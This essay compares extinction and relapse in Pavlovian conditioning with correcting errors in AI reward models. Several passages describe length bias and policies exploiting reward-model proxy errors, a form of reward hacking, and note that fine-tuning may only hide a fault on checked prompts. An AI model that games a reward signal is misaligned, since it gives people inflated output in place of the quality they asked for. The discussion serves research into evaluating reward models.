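# Extinction and the return of old errors in learned evaluators, from Pavlovian conditioning to AI reward models

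## Conditioning, learned evaluators and reward models

Extinction, in the psychology of learning, is the fading of a learned response when the event it anticipates stops happening. In the textbook case, an experimenter places a rat in a chamber, plays a tone and follows it with a brief electric shock to the feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* defines freezing in rodents as the absence of all movement except breathing. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, often in a different chamber, and the rat freezes less and less until it shows no visible reaction. Yet if the experimenter plays the tone outside that second chamber, the rat freezes again, although it has received no further shock.

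Results of this kind have convinced most researchers that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviewed the evidence and its bearing on relapse after treatment for anxiety. AI developers face a related problem. Many AI systems learn from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score their outputs. When a reward model gives high scores to the wrong outputs, developers often train it further on corrected examples, but it is not obvious whether this removes the fault or hides it.

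### The vocabulary of conditioning

Psychologists call the tone a conditioned stimulus, or cue, which is a neutral signal that comes to predict an important event. The shock is the unconditioned stimulus, or outcome, an event that matters to the animal without any learning. The freezing that the tone comes to produce is the conditioned response. In a hungry dog, where the outcome is often food, the response might be salivation. Context is the background in which learning takes place. In rat experiments this is usually the chamber, but Bouton also counts the animal's internal state under a drug and the passage of time. Extinction means both the procedure of presenting the cue without the outcome and the fall in responding that follows.

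### Pavlov's account of extinction

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, described a lecture demonstration with a dog that had learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. He sounded the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without giving food, and each time he counted the drops of saliva and timed the delay before the first. The count fell unevenly, rising at one point from 5 drops to 7, which he attributed to a small disturbance in the audience. By the last trial the dog produced 3 drops after a delay of 13 seconds. Pavlov continued his lecture and sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later. The dog produced 6 drops, the first after 5 seconds.

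Pavlov chose the term extinction because it committed him to no theory of the mechanism, and he then reached a theory by elimination. He argued that extinction could not destroy the connection, because every well-established response came back by itself, some within minutes and others after hours. Nor did a tired salivary gland explain it, since the gland kept working through long sessions in which food did follow the cue, and a fresh taste of the outcome quickly restored an extinguished response. An experiment by his colleague Perelzweig gave evidence against fatigue in the nervous system. Perelzweig taught a dog that a touch on the skin together with a cold stimulus predicted acid in the mouth. The cold stimulus alone drew no saliva, yet after he had applied it alone three times without acid, the touch no longer drew saliva either. It is hard to see how a pathway could tire when it had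 produced no response.

The remaining explanation was inhibition, an active process that holds the response down. Pavlov had more direct evidence for it than the response's return over time. In one dog, the response to the sight of meat powder normally took between half an hour and an hour to recover after extinction. When the experimenter put weak acid in the dog's mouth instead of waiting, the meat powder drew an almost complete response about five minutes later. The acid gave the dog no information about meat, so it had probably interrupted something that was holding the old response back. Zavadsky, another colleague, found that the effect was short-lived, with a considerable recovery 40 seconds after the saliva caused by the acid had stopped and only a trace after about seven minutes. Pavlov called the phenomenon dis-inhibition.

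He has good evidence that extinction does not completely destroy the original association. His evidence is weaker on whether extinction leaves the association fully intact, because a somewhat weakened association may still be strong enough to bring the response back at full size.

### Learning and performance

Experimenters can measure only what an animal does, such as how much it salivates or how long it freezes, and must infer what it has learned. This inference is least reliable when the animal shows no response. Pavlov noticed that if he kept presenting a cue after the response had disappeared, the extinction deepened and the response took longer to recover. He called this "silent extinction beyond the zero". Two dogs that both produce no saliva can therefore differ in how far extinction has gone.

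Two competing hypotheses could explain a response that has fallen to zero. The erasure hypothesis is that extinction reverses the change that stored the original association. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, trace this view to a large class of classical models that give each association a single strength, which goes up when the outcome follows the cue and down when it does not. The suppression hypothesis is that the original association stays in memory and something else stops its expression. Pavlov's inhibition is one version. Bouton instead compares an extinguished cue to an ambiguous word. A shout of "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. Similarly, an extinguished tone can mean shock or no shock, depending on the context.

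If extinction completely erases the association, the animal should respond to the cue as it would to a new one. Waiting or moving the animal to another room should not revive the response, and relearning should take about as many pairings as first learning did. If the association survives, some change of circumstances should bring the response back without any new pairing of cue and outcome, and relearning may be quicker than first learning.

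The return of a response without new pairings shows that some of the original learning survived extinction. If the response doesn't return, that is much weaker evidence of erasure, because the experimenter may not have found the condition that would bring it back. Extinction could also do both, weakening an association while suppressing what remains of it. Gershman and colleagues describe the view that extinction is simply unlearning as widely rejected, while *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* allows that erasure may occur in some cases.

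### Learned evaluators

The rat has learned to predict something bad when it hears the tone. A learned evaluator is any learned system, in a brain or a machine, that predicts how good or bad something is. To learn, it needs a signal that serves as ground truth for checking its predictions. In an animal, that signal is the inborn response to events such as food or pain. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Pavlov's Dog*, Pavlov explained that inborn responses are permanent, and that an animal could live by them alone only if its surroundings never changed. Because surroundings do change, the animal also needs temporary connections that it can acquire and revise.

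The size of the learned response also depends on the ground truth. Pavlov's colleague Babkin gave a dog a bitter extract of quassia, which drew 1.71 cubic centimetres of saliva on average. The sight of the extract alone came to draw 0.3 in a minute. Tasting acid drew far more saliva than tasting quassia, and the sight of acid drew 0.9.

Reward models learn from human preference labels, as animals learn from food and pain. The labels are a less secure ground truth because an animal's response to a shock is built into its body, whereas a label records which of two texts one person picked on one occasion, perhaps in a hurry.

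### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two things than to give each a mark out of ten, and their comparisons are often more reliable. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied comparisons to agents in simulated environments. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, called them equal, or marked them as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. The researchers then fitted a reward function to explain the choices.

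The usual statistical tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which turns the formula into

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

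Equal scores for a and b give a probability of 0.5 that a is preferred. A lead of one point for a gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. In a language application, a and b are two answers to the same prompt. Engineers take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number per answer instead of the next word. They then adjust the network to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labelled pairs. The loss is about 2.13 if the network scores the chosen answer two points below the rejected one, and about 0.13 if it scores it two points above. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has a size equal to one minus the probability that the network gives to the chosen answer. Training on a pair therefore changes the network very little once it ranks that pair correctly by a wide margin.

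The loss depends only on differences between scores. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. A deeper ambiguity concerns which features of the answers people prefer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not resolve this. If good answers in the data also tend to be long, the labels may not show whether people chose them for quality or length.

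### From scores to behaviour

Developers use the reward model to train a policy, the AI model that produces the outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the policy to imitate, then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, so only the reward model evaluated its answers. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, then training a new reward model and a new policy.

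Policy training works by trial and selection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes one current method, in which the policy generates a group of answers to one prompt and the reward model scores each of them. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the group average is 1. The update makes the answer that scored 2 more likely and the answer that scored 0 less likely, and does not push the other two in either direction. Most methods add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Baldo and colleagues observe that, for mathematics and code, developers have now mostly replaced preference models with checks that a program can run, such as unit tests. Preference models are still used for open-ended work, such as creative writing or clinical counselling, where no program can check the answer.

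A proxy error is a feature that a reward model rewards although it is not what people want. The standard example is length, which Lamparth and colleagues still treat as a recurring one in 2026. Suppose a reward model adds a hundredth of a point for every token (a word or piece of a word), whatever the answer contains. An answer of 230 tokens then gains 1.3 points over an equally good answer of 100 tokens, and the model predicts that people will choose the longer one 79% of the time. Policy training magnifies the error. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.5, the 1.3-point bonus makes the longer answer about 13 times more likely relative to the shorter one than it was before training.

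In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a reward model for long-form question answering, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the rise in score came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained. The figure was 27% for synthetic dialogue and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, so the size of the error depends heavily on the data. Longer answers can be more informative, and Singhal and colleagues grant that some of the preference for length may be legitimate.

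### The old error after correction

Developers who find such an error can collect new pairs in which people chose the shorter answer and continue training on those, which is called fine-tuning. They can also relabel old pairs and train on them again. If they start over from a network that never saw the faulty labels, the network contains no trace of them. But starting over is expensive, and a policy already trained on the faulty scores keeps whatever habits it acquired from them. Continuing from the existing weights closely resembles extinction, because in both cases a learned predictor receives evidence against its old prediction and the visible error declines.

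The parallel has limits. The rat's prediction was correct when the rat learned it, and the world then changed, whereas the reward model's preference for length was never what people wanted. Relabelling also resembles counterconditioning, in which the experimenter pairs a tone with shock and later with food, more than it resembles extinction, in which the experimenter omits the outcome. Bouton, however, treats both as new learning on top of old. A frozen network does not change with time, so Pavlov's 23-minute wait has no direct equivalent unless the network is trained further in between.

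Suppose a faulty reward model scores an answer as q + b × length, where q is the answer's quality. One possible correction erases the error by driving b to zero. Another leaves b unchanged and adds an offsetting term, −b × length × g, where g is close to 1 on prompts like those in the correction data and close to 0 elsewhere. On the correction data, the two corrected networks have nearly identical scores and losses, and because both now rank the answer pairs correctly, little training signal remains. On other kinds of prompt, the second network still favours long answers almost as much as before. Correct scores on the prompts that developers checked therefore don't show whether fine-tuning or relabelling removed the old error or only suppressed it on those prompts.

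## Four ways an extinguished response comes back

Psychologists test what an animal still remembers after extinction by changing one thing and watching whether the response returns. They can let time pass (spontaneous recovery), move the animal to another place (renewal) or present the outcome again without the cue (reinstatement). They can also pair the cue with the outcome again and measure how fast the animal relearns (rapid reacquisition).

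Each test needs its own control, because a response can rise for reasons unrelated to the old learning. Fear sometimes grows over time on its own. A room may frighten a rat no matter what sound it hears there, and a rat that has just had a shock may freeze at almost anything.

### Spontaneous recovery

Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, gave rats seven pairings of a tone with a footshock. An hour later he played the tone 20 times without the shock, and the rats froze less. He then waited 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days before playing the tone again. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* reports that Quirk used a different group of rats for each delay, that the rats spent the delay in their home cages, and that conditioning and extinction took place in the same context. Testing the same rats repeatedly would have extinguished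 the response further, because each test played the tone without a shock. The longer Quirk waited, the more the rats froze, and by day 10 the response had recovered completely.

The extinguished rats could have frozen more as the days passed only because fear can grow over time without further training, an effect called incubation. Quirk also kept rats that went through conditioning but not extinction, and comparing the two groups indicated that incubation was not the cause.

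Quirk then played more tones without shock to the rats whose freezing had fully recovered, and they stopped freezing sooner than they had the first time. If the memory of extinction had vanished by day 10, the second extinction should have taken as long as the first. He concluded that separate systems learn conditioning and extinction, and that each keeps a long-term memory. Lebron (2004) describes the two memories as competing for control of behaviour. On this view, a response recovers spontaneously when the conditioning memory regains control, and both memories remain afterwards.

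Leising, Wong and Blaisdell (2015), in *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of spatial behavior in pigeons*, describe a different control that doesn't need separate groups. Each animal learns about two cues, and the experimenter then extinguishes both, testing one right after extinction and the other after a longer interval. In another version, the experimenter extinguishes the two cues at different times and tests them in the same session, so that the animal's age, health and mood are the same for both. But if the animal learned about both cues on the same day, the cue extinguished earlier also had a shorter gap between training and extinction.

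Rescorla (2004), in *Spontaneous recovery varies inversely with the training–extinction interval*, found that the longer he waited between training and extinction, the less the response later recovered. This is a problem for the simplest explanation of spontaneous recovery, that the memory of extinction fades with time and the memory of training does not. On that explanation, recovery should depend on the time since extinction, not on the interval before it. Rescorla points to a similar effect in people, whose recall of two conflicting things, such as two lists, depends on the interval between learning them.

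Other laboratories have found a more complicated relation when extinction begins very soon after training. In *Different mechanisms of fear extinction*, Myers, Ressler and Davis reported little or no recovery when extinction came between ten minutes and an hour after conditioning, and suggested that early extinction may work by unlearning. Yet fear recovered completely in Quirk's rats, which also had a gap of one hour. In *Long-term maintenance of immediate or delayed extinction*, Johnson, Escobar and Kimble (2010) found that immediate extinction in rats left more recovery than delayed extinction when the test came relatively soon afterwards, and less when it came relatively late. A single process of fading does not easily explain all these results. Spontaneous recovery probably has several sources, which would also help explain why it occurs in so many kinds of conditioning.

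The time it takes for fear to return varies too. Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, shocked rats in a chamber and measured their fear of the chamber, with no tone. A 30-minute extinction session followed a day later. The rats froze little when tested the day after extinction, and groups retested 7 or 14 days later still froze little. Fear came back in the groups retested after 21 or 28 days. Little can be concluded from the contrast with Quirk's ten days, because the two experiments differed in the cue and in the timing and amount of extinction.

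The evidence from people is more mixed. Human experiments usually compare a danger cue, which sometimes comes with a mild shock, with a safe cue, which never does. In *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, a study with over 100 participants, responses to the two cues no longer differed at the end of extinction. When the participants came back, they rated the danger cue as more frightening than the safe one, startled more strongly in its presence and expected the shock more. The standardised difference between the cues was large for expectancy (1.35) but small for fear ratings (0.29) and startle (0.25). Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, showed no recovery. Recovery was no greater after two weeks than after one day, which is hard to reconcile with the steady increase in Quirk's rats. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports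 similarly mixed results. One of the studies it covers found far more fear on every measure a week after extinction than on the same day, while others found no significant return after 48 hours.

### Renewal

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response outside the place where it was extinguished. Bouton and Bolles (1979) and Bouton and King (1983) taught rats to fear a cue in one chamber, extinguished the fear in a second chamber and found that it came back in the first. Bouton and Bolles also found that the fear came back in a third chamber. Researchers call these designs ABA and ABC, where the letters stand for the contexts of conditioning, extinction and test.

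| Design | Conditioning | Extinction | Test | Did the outcome ever occur in the test context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | Yes |
| ABC | A | B | C | No |
| AAB | A | A | B | No |

The last column matters because an ABA result might mean only that the rat remembers shocks happening in chamber A. In the other two designs, the rat has never been shocked where the test takes place, so the return of fear must depend on the rat having left the extinction context.

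Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, ran the ABA and ABC designs in closely matched experiments with 32 rats each. The chambers looked, smelled and felt different. One, for example, had aniseed extract by the door and a black stripe on its walls, and another had pine cleaner and a checkerboard pattern. In the ABA experiment, the rats received five pairings of a 20-second tone with a footshock in chamber A. Then, on each of four days, they heard the tone 15 times without shock in chamber B, for a total of 60 extinction trials. They also spent an equally long session in chamber A each day with neither tone nor shock, which kept the two chambers equally familiar and gave any fear of A itself a chance to fade.

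Charles and colleagues then tested every rat in both chambers on different days, some in A first and others in B first, so each rat served as its own control. On the first test tone, 30 of the 32 rats froze more in A than in B. The difference lasted only three tones, presumably because testing without shock is further extinction, this time in A.

In the ABC experiment, 29 of the 32 rats froze more in the neutral chamber C than in B on the first tone, but the difference lasted only two tones. Over all five tones, 21 rats froze more in C than in B, whereas 27 froze more in A than in B in the ABA experiment. Renewal looks somewhat weaker in the ABC experiment, though Charles and colleagues found no reliable difference in its size when they analysed the two experiments together. A weaker effect would make sense if returning to the place of the shocks helps a rat recall them.

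They also tested whether the rats had come to regard B as safe or A as dangerous, which would have changed how much they froze to any sound. The researchers paired a new sound, a click, with shock in a separate chamber, then played it in the extinction chamber and the renewal chamber. The rats froze about equally to the click in both, so they had learned only that the tone is not followed by shock in B. Psychologists call a context like this a negative occasion setter. It signals which of two relationships between cue and outcome currently holds, without itself signaling threat or safety.

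AAB renewal has been the hardest to obtain. Two earlier experiments in Bouton's laboratory did not produce it, though one of them had only four rats in the group that could have shown it. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, tried again with 16 rats and a measure called conditioned suppression. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. A frightened rat presses less, so the researchers counted presses during a 60-second cue (x) and in the 60 seconds before it (y), then calculated x / (x + y). A rat that presses 40 times before the cue and 10 times during it scores 0.2. A score of 0.5 means the cue has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing during the cue.

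Bouton and Ricker paired darkness with a shock 12 times in chamber A. By the last pairing, the average suppression ratio was 0.15. After 32 presentations of darkness without shock in the same chamber, it was no longer distinguishable from 0.5, which means no suppression. The rats had meanwhile pressed the lever just as often in chamber B, without any cues or shocks. When the cue appeared in B, they suppressed their pressing significantly more than in A. Before the cue came on, they pressed at about the same rate in both chambers, so B itself did not frighten them.

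Another possible explanation was that the change of chamber had revived the pause rats often make when the lights go out for the first time, a reaction that wears off within a trial or two. In a further experiment, Bouton and Ricker therefore used a cue for food and counted how often the rats put their heads into the food cup. A startled pause would reduce these visits, whereas renewal would increase them. The rats averaged 10.54 visits during the last conditioning trial and 0.36 during the last extinction trial, and the visits went up again in the second chamber.

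More extinction does not necessarily prevent renewal. Charles and colleagues found renewal after 12 times as many extinction trials as conditioning trials, and Bouton and Swartzentruber (1989) found it after very long extinction training. The age of the memory made no difference either. In each experiment by Charles and colleagues, half of the rats waited 27 days between conditioning and extinction instead of one. They extinguished at the same rate as the other rats and showed about as much renewal.

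However, the renewed response is often smaller than the original. Bouton and King found that rats whose response had been renewed responded less than rats that had never gone through extinction. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues conclude in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (2006) that extinction is only partly specific to its context. The rats may have treated the test chamber as somewhat similar to the extinction chamber, or some of what they learned in extinction may apply everywhere.

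### Reinstatement

In a reinstatement experiment, the experimenter extinguishes the response to a cue, gives the animal the outcome a few times without the cue, and later presents the cue alone. The response returns even though the animal has had no new pairing of the cue and the outcome. Pavlov saw extinguished salivation come back after the animal received the outcome again, and Rescorla and Heth (1975) demonstrated the effect with fear of a cue that had been paired with shock.

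Reinstatement depends on where the new shocks are given. Bouton and Bolles, Bouton and King and several later groups compared rats shocked in the chamber where they would be tested with rats given the same number of shocks in a different chamber. The rats shocked in the different chamber showed no reinstatement. If the new shocks worked by reminding the rat how unpleasant shocks are, or by leaving it jumpy, their location would not have mattered.

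Bouton and colleagues attribute the result to the context. A rat that receives a shock without warning associates the shock with its surroundings, and when the tone sounds there again, the expectation of danger brings back the fear of the tone. Two other findings fit this explanation. Reinstatement tends to be stronger in rats that fear the chamber more, as measured separately. If the rat spends a long time in the chamber after the shocks, with nothing happening, its fear of the chamber fades and reinstatement does not occur.

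Bouton (1984) tested whether fear of a room simply adds to fear of a cue, in which case a frightening room would increase fear of any cue. The experiment compared two cues that drew the same low level of fear. One had been conditioned and then largely extinguished, while the other had received only a little conditioning and no extinction. Shocks in the test chamber increased fear of the extinguished cue but had no effect on fear of the other. The rat's present danger therefore seems to matter mainly for a cue that has signaled both shock and no shock.

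Morris and colleagues later found that shocks given outside the test chamber can also reinstate fear if the rat has just been somewhere dangerous. They extinguished fear of a cue, shocked the rats in a second chamber, later returned them to that chamber without shock, and then tested the cue in a third chamber. Fear of the cue returned if the test came two minutes after the visit to the dangerous chamber but not if it came 24 hours later, and a visit to a safe chamber had no such effect. Rats that met the cue soon after the dangerous visit were still afraid of it a day later. Reinstatement therefore does not always require the outcome to occur in the place of the test, because a state of fear that the rat brings with it can also restore the response if the rat meets the cue soon enough.

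Reinstatement does not occur in every kind of conditioning. In eyeblink conditioning, a cue comes before a mild shock near the eye, and the animal learns to close its eyelid in advance. When experimenters used designs that produce reinstatement in other kinds of conditioning, the extinguished eyeblink recovered with time but was not reinstated. Shocks to the feet made the animals fear the chamber more than shocks near the eye did. This difference could help explain the result if reinstatement works by making the surroundings frightening.

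### Rapid reacquisition

The fourth effect requires new pairings of the cue and the outcome after conditioning and extinction. The experimenter compares how quickly subjects learn this time with the speed of first learning, usually in a naive group that receives its first pairings at the same time.

Context fear allows an especially simple version of the test. In *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, rats received one 0.75-milliampere shock in a chamber on each of two days, then had either 2 or 12 sessions there without shock. The researchers staggered the initial training so that both groups finished extinction at the same time. Both groups regained their fear rapidly when the shocks resumed. Further experiments in the study indicated that this effect was associative, meaning that it came from what the rats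 had learned about the chamber and not just from having been shocked before. Neither the number nor the length of the extinction sessions tested made a difference. Haubrich and colleagues found that a single session with a weak shock brought back fear in rats that had frozen little the day before, though they did not set out to compare this with first learning.

Faster relearning indicates that something from the first training remains, since an animal with no trace of it would need the full number of pairings. It does not show that the association is intact. Suppose a rat freezes only when the strength of its association is above 30 on some scale, conditioning raises the strength to 100, and extinction weakens it to 25. The rat no longer freezes, so extinction looks complete. If each pairing adds 10, one pairing would restore freezing, whereas a naive rat starting from zero would need four.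 The first rat would relearn quickly even though extinction had erased three quarters of the original learning.

Reacquisition can also be slow. Haubrich and colleagues mention that this can happen after extensive extinction or weak initial conditioning. Slow relearning could mean that extinction destroyed most of the original learning, or even that the animal learned something that resists new learning. Ricker and Bouton (1996) proposed an explanation that involves no destruction, based on the animal's memory of the preceding trials. Pairings usually follow other pairings during conditioning, while trials without the outcome usually follow one another during extinction. The first new pairing after extinction therefore recreates conditions like those of the original training, and the old response returns quickly. An animal can learn to associate recent pairings with further pairings only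 if the original training contained many of them. Ricker and Bouton found that experiments with many initial conditioning trials were especially likely to produce rapid reacquisition.

The explanation predicts that occasionally pairing the cue with the outcome during extinction should slow later relearning, because the animal has then experienced recent pairings during extinction as well as conditioning. Bouton and colleagues tested this in 2004 and found that animals given the extra pairings did relearn more slowly. If extinction only weakened the association, these animals should have relearned faster, since they had more reason to keep expecting the outcome. The speed of relearning therefore depends on more than how much of the association is left.

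### Elapsed time as a change of context

Bouton proposed that spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal because the passage of time changes an animal's context, as a change of chamber does. An animal tested long after extinction would then no longer be in the context where extinction took place. This would give the first two effects a single explanation. But if "context" meant whatever makes a response return, the proposal would explain nothing, so it has to make predictions about time that could turn out to be wrong.

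Bouton and colleagues found that rats could use the time between trials as part of the context. When cues without the outcome came 4 minutes apart during extinction, the response recovered after a 16-minute wait, but it did not when the cues came 16 minutes apart. A theory in which extinction simply fades would have trouble explaining this difference. After 72 hours, the response recovered equally in both groups.

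Rosas and Bouton (1998) found that rats responded more after both a delay and a change of chamber than after either alone. Brooks and Bouton presented a brief visual cue between trials during extinction and again just before the test. The cue reduced spontaneous recovery and renewal, as one would expect if both result from a failure to recall extinction.

The account does not explain why rats that had extinction trials 16 minutes apart showed no recovery when the next interval was only 4 minutes, even though the interval had changed just as much. The rats also learned to respond after 16 minutes and hold back after 4 far more easily than the reverse. Bouton and colleagues take this to mean that animals are limited in how they represent time or use it as a cue. Elapsed time may work partly as a context and partly in some other way, which would also be compatible with Rescorla's finding about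 the gap before extinction.

Internal states can also serve as contexts. Bouton's group extinguished fear in rats that had received a benzodiazepine, a type of tranquilliser, and the fear returned when the rats were off the drug. An injection of the stress hormone ACTH after extinction caused rats to resume an avoidance response, but not if the researchers had suppressed the release of ACTH during the original training. ACTH seems to have revived the response because it had been part of the context in which the rats first learned it.

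### Why extinction depends on context more than first learning does

Conditioning is usually less tied to the place where it happened than extinction is. A rat that learns to fear a tone in one chamber usually fears it in another, often with no detectable loss. Bouton and King found no loss when they changed the chamber between conditioning and extinction, but the fear returned when they changed it after extinction. Conditioned fear also persists over time. The rats that Charles and colleagues left for 27 days between conditioning and extinction froze as much as those left for one day.

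Bouton, working with Ricker, proposed that extinction adds a second association that inhibits the response, and that this association operates only when both the cue and the extinction context are present. The original association needs only the cue, so the response returns when the animal encounters the cue outside that context. The proposal doesn't explain why the inhibitory association depends on context when the original doesn't.

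Experiments have not supported the explanation that inhibition is in general more dependent on context than excitation, the kind of association that produces a response. Researchers can train an inhibitory cue without extinction by presenting it together with a cue for the outcome and leaving out the outcome whenever the two appear together. According to *Contextual control of first- and second-learned excitation* (2009), Bouton and Nelson found that inhibition learned this way transfers to a new context without loss.

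A second answer is that the order of learning matters. While a cue has only one meaning, the animal has no need to consider where it is. When the cue acquires a second meaning, the context helps the animal tell which one applies, and the animal may start to pay attention to it. Whatever the animal learns second will then depend on the context, whether a dangerous tone has become safe or a safe tone has become dangerous. Nelson (2002) found evidence for this by conditioning both kinds of association to a tone. If this answer is right, extinction is fragile because it is learned second, and later corrections to any learned prediction could be fragile for the same reason.

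### How much of the original learning survives

In spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement, the response returns without any new pairing, so some of the original learning must survive extinction. Rapid reacquisition supports the same conclusion less directly. But the four effects do not measure how much of the original learning remains.

Bouton and King's renewed rats responded less than rats that had never gone through extinction. Extinction might have erased part of the original learning, or suppression might equally have carried over from the extinction chamber to the test chamber, with nothing lost. Quirk's rats recovered completely by day 10, which makes substantial erasure look unlikely in his experiment. But they extinguished faster the second time, so they were not in the same state as rats without extinction, and equal freezing can therefore accompany quite different learning.

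A response that fails to return after extinction may not have been erased. In one set of experiments, rats learned to avoid water sweetened with saccharin, and after eight extinction trials the aversion did not recover even over 49 days. Yet these rats drank the saccharin only as readily as plain water, while rats that had never learned the aversion strongly preferred the saccharin. Some of the original learning apparently remained, although the standard test for spontaneous recovery had not detected it.

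## Three models of what extinction changes

Psychologists have explained extinction in three main ways. In unlearning models, trials without the outcome undo some or all of the original learning. In inhibition models, the old association stays intact and the animal learns a second one that opposes it. In hidden-cause models, the animal infers that something unseen has changed in its surroundings and starts a separate memory for the new conditions. All three can explain why a response falls to zero, so researchers have to distinguish them by what they predict will happen after extinction.

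### Unlearning by error correction

The best-known model of conditioning is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. As Rescorla explains in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (2003), it treats learning as error correction. On each trial the animal compares the outcome with what it expected, and the strength of every cue that is present changes by a fraction of the gap:

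change in V = k × (λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between a cue and the outcome, and k is the learning rate, a small positive number. λ is the strength the outcome can support, for example 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which serves as the animal's prediction.

Suppose a tone is the only cue and k is 0.3. The first pairing with shock raises the tone's strength from 0 to 0.3, the second to 0.51 and the third to about 0.66. The steps shrink because each shock is less surprising than the last. When the shocks stop, λ drops to 0 and the tone loses 30% of its remaining strength on every trial, so a strength of 1 falls to about 0.03 after ten trials. The model keeps no other record of the link between tone and shock, so this version of the rule predicts none of the four ways a response can return.

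The rule is also a step of gradient descent, the procedure that engineers use to train neural networks. If the error is half the squared gap, ½(λ − ΣV)², its slope with respect to the strength of any cue present is −(λ − ΣV). Gradient descent moves each strength a small distance against its slope, so the strength of a present cue changes by k × (λ − ΣV), as in the rule. An absent cue contributes nothing to the prediction, so its slope is zero and its strength does not change. Trials without shock can therefore change only the strengths of cues present on those trials.

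The rule's most surprising predictions come from summing the strengths of all the cues present. In Rescorla's laboratory, Lattal and Nakajima (1998) paired a light and two sounds separately with a food pellet until rats responded well to each. They then presented the light with one of the sounds, followed by the same single pellet. If each cue has a strength of about 1, the rats should expect 2 but receive 1, so both cues should lose strength. The rats did respond much less to that sound afterwards than to the other one, even though food had followed it every time.

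A strength can also fall below zero. If shock follows a tone presented alone but never follows the tone and a light together, the total for the pair has to approach 0 while the tone stays near 1, so the light ends up near −1. Psychologists call such cues, which Pavlov had already observed, conditioned inhibitors. They reduce the response to other cues and are hard to turn into signals for the outcome.

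### The chamber as a second cue

The calculation for the tone left out the chamber, which is also present on every trial. Rescorla and Wagner included the chamber in their original paper, and Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones show in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* how much the model's predictions depend on it.

If the tone and the chamber are equally salient, their strengths change by the same amount on each trial. Training in chamber A stops changing them once they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5. Chamber B starts at 0, so the tone there makes the rat expect 0.5. Each trial without shock lowers the tone and B equally until they add up to 0, with the tone at 0.25 and B at −0.25. The prediction is then correct, so learning stops. Chamber B has become an inhibitor, and it protects the tone's remaining strength from further loss.

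| Test chamber | Tone + chamber | Predicted shock |
|---|---|---|
| A, where training took place | 0.25 + 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C, a new chamber | 0.25 + 0 | 0.25 |
| B, where extinction took place | 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |

The rule therefore produces both ABA and ABC renewal, even though extinction has erased half of the tone's strength. Gershman and colleagues say the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that extinction erases the association. Paskewitz and colleagues reply that the model predicts this only if the animal ignores its surroundings.

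In this simple form, the rule cannot explain AAB renewal. If extinction also takes place in A, the strengths of the tone and A both fall from 0.5 to 0, so the tone has no strength left when the rat moves to B. The rule also does not predict spontaneous recovery, because strengths change only during trials and a rat waiting in its home cage has no trials.

The AAB failure depends on leaving out the gaps between trials. Paskewitz and colleagues usually simulated five short time steps before each trial, during which the rat was in the chamber and nothing happened. The animal learns from these steps that the chamber alone is harmless, so the tone acquires most of the strength. Suppose training leaves the tone at 0.9 and A at 0.1. Extinction in A then lowers both by 0.5, to 0.4 and −0.4, and the prediction for the tone in B is 0.4. If extinction takes place in B instead, the tone ends at 0.45,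 and the prediction is 0.55 in A and 0.45 in C. The simulations also produced slightly weaker renewal in AAB than in the other two designs, and experiments that compared the designs directly have found AAB renewal the weakest.

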